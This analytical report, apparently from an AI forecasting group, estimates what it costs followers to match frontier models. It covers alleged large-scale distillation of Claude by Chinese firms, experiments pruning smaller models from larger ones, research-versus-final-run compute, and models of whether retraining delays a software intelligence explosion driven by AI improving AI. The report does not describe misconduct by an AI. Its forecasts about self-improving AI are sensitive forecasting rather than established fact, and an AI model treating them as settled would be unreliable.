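| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026, for April to June | nearly 29 million | 290 billion |
| Alibaba | September 2026, for May to July | over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |
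| DeepSeek | September 2026, for 14 days in July | over 12 million | 120 billion |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested the figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which Epoch AI uses for MiniMax. It may not fit the other companies.

If the claims are right, all but the smallest of these datasets are much larger than the 4 billion tokens used to distil R1. Lambert and Epoch AI both think the amount MiniMax allegedly collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At Fable's price, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million and 1.5 trillion would cost $75 million, although the companies may have used cheaper models. Even $75 million is less than the lowest cost estimate for the 10^26 FLOP run.

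The accused companies have said little. CNN asked the first three for comment, but *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes no reply from them. Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back China's progress.

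Anthropic has an interest in the allegations because it cites them in arguing for limits on chip exports to China, but it isn't the only accuser. OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek in a memo to a congressional committee, and on 8 September US agencies including the FBI named six Chinese companies, among them the four in the table. None of these accounts measures how much the Chinese models improved, so we can't use them to work out how much compute the alleged distillation saved.

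### Cutting a smaller model out of a larger one

A newcomer with the model's weights can use the model as it is or keep training it, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, so it doesn't need to imitate the model's answers. For a version that is cheaper to run, it can also prune the model, which means removing part of the network and retraining the rest.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared pruning with training a small model from random weights. They first trained a parent with the 8-billion-parameter design of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 200 billion tokens. They then removed half its parameters by several methods and retrained what was left on 50 billion more. For comparison, they trained networks of the same reduced shape from scratch, once on 50 billion tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table gives the average score on eight benchmarks:

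| What they removed (method) | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, then 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels within layers (Minitron-width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels, chosen differently (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Layers, channels and attention heads (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
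| Individual weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Individual weights (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

When both models were trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model always scored higher. The best pruned model came within half a point of the parent's 68.6%. When the model trained from scratch got all 250 billion tokens, the result depended on the pruning method. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps its lead only when it removes individual weights, but FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which remove larger parts of the network, also stayed slightly ahead. The differences are around one or two points, and the researchers ran each comparison only once. Removing individual weights also did not make the model faster on the chips they used, and speed is much of the reason to make a model smaller.

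The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of compute. By the paper's figures, the full-size parent takes 1.9 times as much compute per token as a version with half the layers, so training the parent, pruning it and retraining it took about 1.7 times as much compute as the 250-billion-token run from scratch. A developer who has to train the parent first therefore gains little from pruning, just as one who has to train a teacher first loses by distilling.

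The result is quite different for someone who can download a parent model. Xu and colleagues also pruned Meta's released Llama model, which Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. After removing channels, they retrained it on 30 billion tokens. Training from scratch took about 250 billion tokens to reach a similar loss and about 500 billion to reach a similar average score, or 8 to 17 times as many. When they removed whole layers, retraining on 50 billion tokens reached about the same loss as training from scratch on 250 billion, five times as many. These ratios are approximate because the scores are noisy. One model pruned from the team's own parent scored lower after 50 billion tokens than after 30 billion.

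The smaller models still scored lower than the original. After 500 billion tokens of retraining, the version with half of Meta's layers averaged 69.2%, compared with 74.0% for the full model. Heavier pruning also preserves less. When the researchers removed about 81% of the parent's parameters by taking out layers, the pruned model did no better than one trained from random weights, but when they removed channels instead, it kept a five-point advantage. They tested only one model design and didn't combine pruning with distillation, which might have produced better small models.

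### What imitation leaves out

Small students have a narrower range of abilities than their teachers, and an easy test can understate the loss. R1 scores 97% on MATH and the smallest Qwen student scores 84%, but on the harder AIME they score 80% and 29%. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep as broad a range of abilities.

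A student model may also do better on benchmarks than in use, because its developer can ask the teacher questions like those on well-known tests. Anthropic says that the February campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. A developer who wants only those skills may save a great deal, but high scores in them don't show that the student matches the teacher overall.

Buying an existing model's answers can't replace all of the training. Lambert argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task requires large-scale RL. The existing model can help by grading the new model's attempts, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way, but the newcomer still has to build the tasks and pay for the attempts. If this kind of RL makes up half of the match cost and distillation cuts the other half fivefold, the total falls only to 0.6C. If RL's share of developers' compute keeps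 growing, distillation may save followers less than it used to.

The teacher's owner can also withdraw access. Liu notes that most leading providers of closed models forbid rivals to train on their outputs, and Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for such training. A company could also keep its best model for itself or for selected customers, so that followers would have to train on an older model's outputs.

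Epoch AI treats distillation as a way to catch up with the frontier, not to overtake it. This seems almost true by definition, since a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would only match it. The formula from the Apple experiments also has this limit, because it gives the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a positive amount that shrinks to zero as the student and its dataset grow.

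Yet some of the students in those experiments did better than their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues connect this to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model learns from a weaker one without copying all of its mistakes. But this is weak evidence that a follower could overtake a frontier model by distillation alone, because the models were small and were judged by how well they predicted web text. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation.

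Followers can surpass the teacher more reliably if they also learn from something else. Cursor's models beat Kimi K2.5 at coding after further training and RL. In the pruning experiments, half-size models that trained on another 500 billion tokens of ordinary text predicted text better than their parent. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader for a fraction of C, but after that the follower has to pay for its own improvements. These may cost more than they would for the leader, because a small student is usually a worse starting point than the original model.

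## How much of the cost is finding out what works?

A follower that can learn from a leader's answers still has to work out a recipe for its own training run, which can cost several times as much as the run itself. Before a final run, developers test ideas on small models, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that such work accounted for 77–90% of what three AI companies spent on research compute. The match cost C covers only the final run, so it excludes this work.

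A developer trying to match an existing model may avoid much of this expense if it can find out what worked for that model's developer. The developer with the best model has nobody ahead of it to learn from, so it has to pay for new research before each improvement.

### Final runs at three companies

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They didn't disclose how much went on final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it by taking the training compute of each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converting it into dollars using their ranges for chip utilisation and rental prices. Companies pay for research months before a model comes out, so Denain and Wu compared a year of spending with the models released in the year that began one quarter later. For OpenAI,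 they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share on final runs | Cost of final runs | Total ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

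MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million (90% interval), or 4% to 36% of MiniMax's total spending on research compute. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That estimate is too low because Denain and Wu removed the cost of Hailuo's final runs but left in the cost of the research behind them.

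Z.ai's share may be too high. The company reported what it paid other firms for compute but not the cost of research on hardware it owns, so its true total is probably larger.

All three shares would also be higher in FLOP than in dollars, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If OpenAI's chips were half as busy during experiments as during final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP, compared with 9.6% of the dollars.

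Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can skip ideas that leaders have already tried and rejected. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. With only three companies and such wide margins of error, the differences could easily be due to chance.

Even precise final-run shares wouldn't measure how much followers learn from leaders. MiniMax spent about $109 million on everything other than final runs and OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion, but OpenAI's final runs also cost 15 times as much as MiniMax's, and experiments cost less for smaller models. A company might also have a high final-run share because it does little research of its own. A proper test would compare what two companies spent on experiments to reach the same capability.

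### What frontier runs cost in dollars

Older estimates put research at a much smaller multiple of the final run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run, based on what they knew about GPT-3, two open models and Meta's computing infrastructure. OpenAI's ratio for 2024 is about 10. Part of the difference is that Cottier's team counted the development of a single model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research. Companies may also be running more experiments now.

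Cottier and colleagues also broke down the full cost of developing four models released between 2020 and 2023. Research staff accounted for 29–49%, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Without the company stock given to employees, the staff portion falls to 19–33%.

Hardware for the entire development of GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $90 million. The final training run cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, which made it the most expensive run anyone had announced by then. Neither figure includes the cost of acquiring data.

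Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final runs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend had continued after GPT-4, the most expensive run in July 2025 would have cost about $310 million. Epoch AI estimates $490 million for Grok 4, which came out that month, so costs seem to have grown at least as fast as the trend. That trend would reach $1 billion around the start of 2027.

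No leading company has published the cost of a recent final training run, and the latest filings don't include it either. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before selling shares to the American public, on 26 October. According to Tom's Hardware, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The site estimates that training, research and internal use combined took at least $5.93 billion, about five times its figure for a year earlier.

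If final runs took the same share of that $5.93 billion as they did at the three companies above, Anthropic spent between $570 million and $1.3 billion on them in six months. That estimate is for all the models it was training, so a single run would have cost less. The estimate is rough, because the $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, and the share Anthropic spent on final runs could fall outside the range for the other three companies.

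The total is still rising quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Both figures include the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic has begun to publish some detail about how it uses its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. In one week of July, safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The share used for final training runs would be more useful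 for comparing leaders with followers.

Final runs at companies that release open-weight models cost far less. An unfinished draft, *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, puts all the training from DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 at about 3 million GPU-hours, or $12 million at an assumed $4 an hour. At $2 an hour, the same training would cost $6 million.

### What a follower pays

Suppose a leader's total spending on a model is ten times the cost of its final run, close to OpenAI's ratio for 2024. If the final run costs C, experiments cost another 9C. A follower that can skip a share s of the experiments pays

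follower's cost = C + (1 − s) × 9C

For the 10^26 FLOP model, C is about $225 million, so the leader spent $2.25 billion. The last column of this table shows what the follower would pay if better methods had cut the cost of the final run to a third but experiments cost as much as before:

| Experiments the follower can skip | Total cost | In dollars | If the final run costs a third as much |
|---|---|---|---|
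| None | 10C | $2.25 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Half | 5.5C | $1.24 billion | $1.09 billion |
| Nine-tenths | 1.9C | $430 million | $280 million |

Skipping half the experiments saves the follower about $1 billion, more than four times the cost of the final run. Doing the run itself more cheaply saves only $150 million. So if a follower still has to do most of the research, the full cost of matching a model falls much more slowly than the catch-up rate g implies. The last column is somewhat pessimistic, though, because many experiments are small training runs, and better methods make those cheaper too.

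OpenAI came close to skipping nearly all of the experiments when it trained Rerun, but only because the same team had already done them while training OpenAI Five.

### What a follower can learn

A follower can save money just by knowing that something is possible. Suppose each research project costs $100 million and one in four succeeds. The leader then pays an average of $400 million per success. A follower that repeats only the successful projects pays $100 million for each, saving three-quarters of the research cost, even if it learns nothing about how the leader did it. This assumes that the follower's own attempts succeed.

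Usually the follower learns more than that. According to Epoch AI, ideas spread when researchers gossip, change employers, or reconstruct a rival's methods from what it has made public. That public material may be a paper that describes the whole method or a product announcement that gives only a few clues.

Within seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, from a broad description of its design. The team knew, for example, that a single network produced the finished structure from related protein sequences, and that it used attention, as transformers do. DeepMind did not publish the detailed architecture, loss functions and training methods until 15 July 2021, the same day the team published its own system, RoseTTAFold.

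RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard test of how closely predicted structures match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that it took 1.4×10^21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. The academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2 without the details. Some of the gap may be due to the smaller amount of compute, so we can't tell how much was due to the missing details.

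Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first one, o1, in 2024, and several other companies had their own within months. Epoch AI speculates that o1 took ten times as much compute as R1, and repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead was longer than the gap between release dates.

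These companies also had a head start. DeepSeek, for example, already had a strong base model to which it could add RL. The followers' speed in adopting one new technique is therefore not a good guide to how fast a company starting from nothing could match o1.

### What a follower still has to pay for

A follower that knows how a leader trained its model still needs data to train its own. It may read that the leader used expert solutions to hard problems, but it has to buy such solutions, write them or collect them from a rival model's answers. It also needs its own tasks for reinforcement learning.

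Engineering practice is also hard to copy from a paper. A team that keeps its chips at 15% utilisation needs 2.3 times as many GPU-hours for the same run as one that reaches 35%. At $2 per GPU-hour, training the 10^26 FLOP model would cost the first team $375 million and the second $160 million, even if both teams used the same network and data. The less efficient team can close the gap by hiring people who have done the work before, but OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after Epoch AI adjusts for local prices.

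Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times their figure for the final training run. The run used up only a small part of the hardware's value, and the owner could use the rest for other work. A follower can avoid this purchase by renting chips, but it has to find a large enough cluster. Leading companies have already reserved a lot of future capacity. The deals named in Anthropic's filing total roughly $800 billion over about ten years, by Tom's Hardware's count.

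Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day a model came out would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, Epoch AI estimates, and the leader would use those months to improve further.

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner measured the cost of imitating 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development.

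If the same average held for AI, a follower in the worked example would pay 6.5C instead of the leader's 10C by skipping 39% of the experiments. The saving could be larger in AI, because Mansfield's team counted the costs of factories and starting production as well as research, and an imitator still has to build a factory. AI developers also publish many of their methods, which makes imitation easier. But the saving could also be smaller, because developers now keep the details of their best models secret, while patents require an inventor to describe the invention.

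Epoch AI mentions another estimate from economics, that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't the same as the cost of matching a product, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the benefit. It suggests that firms gain a good deal from their rivals' research, though probably not enough for a follower to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

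### The leader also has research to pay for

The holder of an existing model doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it, but a better model requires new ones. For a small improvement with r = 1.3, the new training costs 0.3C if the holder inherits all of the old training. If research again costs nine times as much as training, the improvement costs 3C in total. If the improvement takes as much research as the existing model did, the total is 9.3C.

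A follower that has to do all the experiments itself pays 10C to match the existing model, which is more than the holder pays to improve it in either case. If the follower can skip nine-tenths of the experiments, it pays 1.9C, which is less than the holder pays in either case. If it can skip half, it pays 5.5C, and whether that is more than the holder pays depends on how much research the improvement needs.

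Experiments on old weights found an inherited fraction of about 0.3, at which new training costs C instead of 0.3C. Matching and improving then both cost 10C if the holder's research costs nine times as much as its training and the follower can skip none of that research. Anything the follower learns from the holder makes matching cheaper. Reusing old weights can save at most C, while learning from someone else's experiments can save up to 9C.

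But leaders also learn from followers. DeepSeek has published new methods for attention and for RL that any company can use, and large companies still read the academic literature. Having little compute can push a company to try risky ideas that would greatly reduce how much it needs, while a leader may stick to proven methods because a failed run would cost it much more. Researchers also move in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI and from universities to the largest developers.

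Leaders may benefit more than followers from a borrowed idea, because they can afford to test it at full scale and some methods help more as budgets grow. Epoch AI doubts that followers find new methods faster, since the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. It also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. They wouldn't need to do so if they could copy everything they needed, and leaders would then have much less reason to pay for the research.

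## Would retraining from scratch slow AI systems that improve AI?

Leading AI companies spend several times as much compute on research as on their final training runs. If AI systems could do that research, new methods might arrive faster than developers could train models that use them. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which better AI systems find better methods, which produce still better AI systems. They call it a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Software here means everything except the hardware, including network designs, training procedures and data.

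Many new methods cannot improve an existing model. If each one requires training a new model from scratch, every round of AI systems improving AI takes as long as a full training run. Tom Davidson examined this problem for Forethought in March 2025 and concluded that retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress but not stop it. He estimates a delay of about 20% with a simple argument, but in his spreadsheet model the acceleration takes three times as long.

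### From five doublings to six

Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. His median estimate is about five, once AI does all the research, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. The argument then has three steps:

1. Without retraining, five doublings of software double the pace of progress.
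2. With retraining, each round consists of finding improvements and then training a new model. To double the overall pace, the developer has to halve the time for both.
3. Five doublings halve the time it takes to find improvements. A sixth makes training twice as efficient, and the developer uses it to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time.

With retraining, then, the pace doubles after six doublings instead of five. If the pace doubles after every n doublings, and the first doubling would take a time T at the initial pace, software would become infinitely good after

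n × T ÷ ln 2

If T is one month, the calculated time until progress becomes infinitely fast is 7.2 months for n = 5 and 8.7 months for n = 6, which is 20% longer. In reality, progress would reach some limit first. If a single doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise n from 1 to 2 and double the time. Retraining therefore causes the largest proportional delay in forecasts where progress accelerates fastest.

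The argument treats research and training as consecutive steps. In practice, researchers keep working while a model trains, so the delay could be smaller.

### Why the spreadsheet gives a longer delay

The spreadsheet starts with an AI system that can do all AI research and took 10^29 FLOP and 100 days to train. In the version without retraining, the developer then uses all the training chips for research, and every discovery improves the AI immediately. In the version with retraining, the developer uses half the chips for research and half for further training, and the AI's research output rises in proportion to its effective training compute.

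| Doublings before the pace doubles (n) | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not reported |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Each figure is the time until software becomes infinitely good. Davidson's main comparison, 16 months against 5, uses n = 3 instead of n = 5, but that difference doesn't explain the disagreement. With n = 3, the simple argument gives four doublings instead of three, a delay of one-third, which would turn 5 months into about 7, not 16.

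The main cause is the length of the first run. In the simple argument, developers have been shortening their runs as progress sped up. The spreadsheet starts with software progress about ten times faster than in early 2025, but with runs as long as they were then. If runs had shortened in proportion, the first would take 10 days instead of 100. At the spreadsheet's initial pace, software doubles about every 35 days, so a 100-day run lasts nearly three doublings. With a 30-day run, the delay shrinks to a factor of two.

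Part of the delay also comes from how the spreadsheet divides the chips. The version with retraining gives research half as many chips, which in this model halves the speed of research. That would turn 5 months into 10 even if training took no time. Which estimate is better depends on how suddenly AI takes over the research. If it happens gradually, developers have time to shorten their training runs first.

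Forethought's description of the spreadsheet also contains two apparent mistakes. In the text, effective training compute grows "more than 3X" in the first 100 days and 100-fold in the first 200. The table beside it shows 2.5-fold growth after 100 days (from 10^29 to 2.5×10^29 FLOP) and 13-fold growth after 200 (to 1.3×10^30). If the table is right, the text greatly overstates how fast the AI improves in the first six months. The mistakes don't affect the totals of 5 and 16 months if those come directly from the spreadsheet, as they probably do.

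### How much the new model inherits

In Davidson's spreadsheet, the developer keeps adding training to one model instead of training new ones from scratch, and the old training never loses its value. He calls this continuous retraining. In the cost model, this means φ is always 1, even if the AI invents a completely different kind of network. In experiments on small language models, φ was about 0.3 at best for a modest improvement, and none of the experiments involved such a radical change.

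Ege Erdil, another researcher, made a version of the spreadsheet in which every new model is trained from scratch, so φ is 0. Forethought mentions it but doesn't report its results. If the developer divides its chips in the same way, training from scratch can't be faster than continuous retraining, which does the same new training and also keeps the old. The 16 months are therefore a minimum for Erdil's version under Davidson's other assumptions.

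We calculate from Davidson's numbers that building on an existing model, rather than retraining from scratch, makes a large difference in the early months and very little later on. Half the chips perform 5×10^26 FLOP a day. After 60 days, training methods are four times as efficient, and continuous retraining has brought the model to 1.6×10^29 effective FLOP. Training a new model to that level would take 0.4×10^29 actual FLOP, or another 80 days. Once methods are 100 times as efficient, however, a developer can match the original model with 10^27 FLOP, or two days of training.

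### How short could a frontier run be?

Forethought's figure of about three months for a frontier training run dates from March 2025. Epoch AI assumed 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. Developers rarely publish the length of their runs, so it is hard to tell whether runs have become shorter since. Cursor released Composer 2.5 two months after Composer 2, which suggests that a large round of training can fit into that time, although Cursor may have started that round before it released Composer 2.

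Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, expect developers to choose shorter training runs if progress speeds up, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date when it was finished. In their example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, so the developer can cut a two-month run to 20 days and still train with ten times as much effective compute as before.

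They add that runs could eventually approach zero length as long as each is somewhat faster than the last. But for an explosion, the runs have to keep shrinking by a large enough proportion. If each run takes 80% as long as the one before, starting from 100 days, an unlimited number of runs fits into 500 days. If the runs instead take 100, 50, 33 and 25 days, and so on, the total grows without limit even though each run is shorter than the last.

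Better methods have made it possible to train a given model faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Frontier developers have mostly used such gains to train better models rather than to shorten their training runs.

A developer could also put more chips on each run. Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4 comes to about 100 days on 100,000 H100s, or 50 days on 200,000. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could free some up by interrupting its experiments, since final runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. But doubling the chips rarely halves the time, because training consists of many steps that have to happen in order. More chips let the model process more data in each step, with diminishing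 benefit. At the rate OpenAI saw with Rerun, eight times the chips would shorten a 100-day run only to 40 days and use 3.2 times the compute.

RL may be even harder to shorten. If a model writes 100 tokens a second and each attempt at a task takes a million tokens, an attempt lasts almost three hours. If the developer updates the model 1,000 times and waits for new attempts before each update, the run takes nearly four months, however many chips the developer has. Developers can save time by starting new attempts before the previous update is finished, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself.

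Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if developers can't spread training over enough chips. In the simple argument, one doubling of efficiency halves the length of a training run. If halving it took three doublings, the pace would double after eight doublings instead of six, and retraining would make the acceleration take 60% longer instead of 20%.

### Improving AI without a new run

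An AI system that does research can speed up progress without becoming more capable. If its developer can run it with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) list several ways to reduce the compute needed without training a new frontier model. The developer can store the weights with fewer digits, remove some of them, reuse earlier calculations when an AI agent rereads the same text, or give easy tasks to a smaller model.

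They estimate that the efficiency of running AI doubles once or twice each time total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress would accelerate even if models never became more capable. But they start from data on how much less compute it takes to train image-recognition systems, and assume that part of this saving comes from smaller networks. Those smaller networks would still need to be trained, so the estimate doesn't show that an explosion could happen without retraining.

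Some of these savings also have low limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program using a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Better prompts, better tools and short fine-tuning can also raise capability, but post-training as large as Cursor's can delay progress just as pre-training does.

Eth and Davidson also suggest that AI researchers might find ways to modify existing models directly, or replace machine learning with a method that needs little training. They call the question open because these approaches may fail or stop producing improvements.

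### What later models assume

Davidson and Houlden later tested the retraining objection in a larger simulation. It starts with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They repeat the simulation thousands of times, drawing the uncertain quantities at random, and count how often progress accelerates sharply. In the version with retraining, training runs become half as long each time the pace of software progress doubles.

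| Total AI progress at recent rates | Time it takes | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 14% |

Retraining hardly changes the results and even seems to make rapid progress slightly more likely. The small increase could be due to chance, or it could be because retraining reduces slowdowns as well as accelerations. In many of the simulations, progress slows down, and the developer can then do longer training runs, which produce better models.

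The effect is also small because acceleration is usually gentle in this simulation. The number of doublings before the pace doubles is

n = 1 ÷ (p × (1 − 1/ρ))

Here ρ is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles, and p is how many times the pace doubles when the number of AI researchers working in parallel doubles. At the median values of ρ = 1.2 and p = 0.3, n is 20, although the paper elsewhere gives a rough median of 5. Raising n from 20 to 21 makes a difference of only 5%. Even at the most extreme values of ρ = 3.6 and p = 0.6, n is 2.3.

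The simulation doesn't determine how long the first run would take. Davidson and Houlden say they allowed for training time when they estimated the initial speed-up, which has a median of 8. A three-month run would have to shrink to about 11 days to keep up with an eightfold speed-up. If it didn't, the larger delays in the spreadsheet would be more realistic. In *AI 2027*, a scenario they compare with their own, about eight months pass between AI that codes better than any human and AI that far surpasses the best human AI researchers. That is enough time for only two 100-day runs in a row.

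*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a delay between an improvement and the better research system it leads to. The delay limits how fast improvements can amplify each other, but not whether they do. That depends on whether each improvement leads to more than enough further progress to make up for research getting harder. If it leads to 1.5 times the progress needed, its effect grows at most 1.5-fold per delay, however much research the developer does. Burtsev assumes a delay of six months, without measuring it. The model is consistent with Davidson's view that retraining wouldn't block self-amplifying progress. It also shows how much an ever-faster explosion depends on training runs becoming ever shorter.

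Cunningham and colleagues leave out the delay. In their model, better algorithms raise capability at once, and they ask whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their calculation uses two estimates:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.
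- Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 (the number e) raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points.

For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. The researchers estimate that each point actually raises it by 9%, because Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. On these numbers, AI isn't yet improving itself fast enough to sustain the acceleration, even with no time lost to retraining.

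The gap between 9% and 15% isn't large compared with the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the benefit per point has been rising. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Anson Ho's estimate for all training, and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough.

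### Critics who expect progress to run out

Some sceptics think an explosion would end before retraining mattered much. Davidson and Houlden say that Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett doubt it would improve algorithms more than tenfold. A tenfold improvement is about 3.3 doublings, fewer than the five that Davidson thinks it takes to double the pace of progress even without retraining.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the rest to people. Experience with small models partly supports this view. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster, but The Decoder reports that AI agents have contributed little so far. Retraining time can't explain their small contribution, because each run in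 the contest is very short.

A fixed stock of chips may also limit how much better algorithms can help. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important past improvements save more compute at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, capability stops rising once A exceeds T, and faster retraining wouldn't help. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit larger budgets because their budgets kept growing, in which case AI systems working with a fixed number of chips might look for other kinds of improvement.

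## How far behind do followers stay, and what do limits on training compute count?

A developer that can't afford to match the best existing model has to wait until better methods bring the cost down. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could wait six months to two years, depending on how fast methods improve. In 2026 the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

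### How long a follower has to wait

Suppose a leader has just trained a model with C FLOP and a follower has only C/B FLOP available, so B is 10 if the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Better methods divide the match cost by the catch-up rate g each year. Let h now be the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year. If the follower's dollar budget stays the same, h is the factor by which compute gets cheaper each year, about 1.4 by the earlier estimate. If the follower raises more money, h is larger.

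After τ years the follower can afford C × h^τ ÷ B, and matching the model takes C ÷ g^τ. The two are equal when

(g × h)^τ = B

which gives τ = ln B ÷ ln(g × h). For a follower with a tenth of the compute, the wait is:

| Catch-up rate g | Follower's compute stays the same (h = 1) | Grows 1.4-fold a year | Grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 months | 19 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 13 months | 8 months |
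| 20 | 9 months | 8 months | 6 months |

A follower with a hundredth of the compute waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. These waits do not include the time the training run takes.

If the leader's compute also grows h-fold a year, B stays constant and the follower can match each of the leader's models, but always τ years later.

### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

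This is a lenient test, because an open model passes if it scores higher in 5% of the resampled estimates. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. The open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

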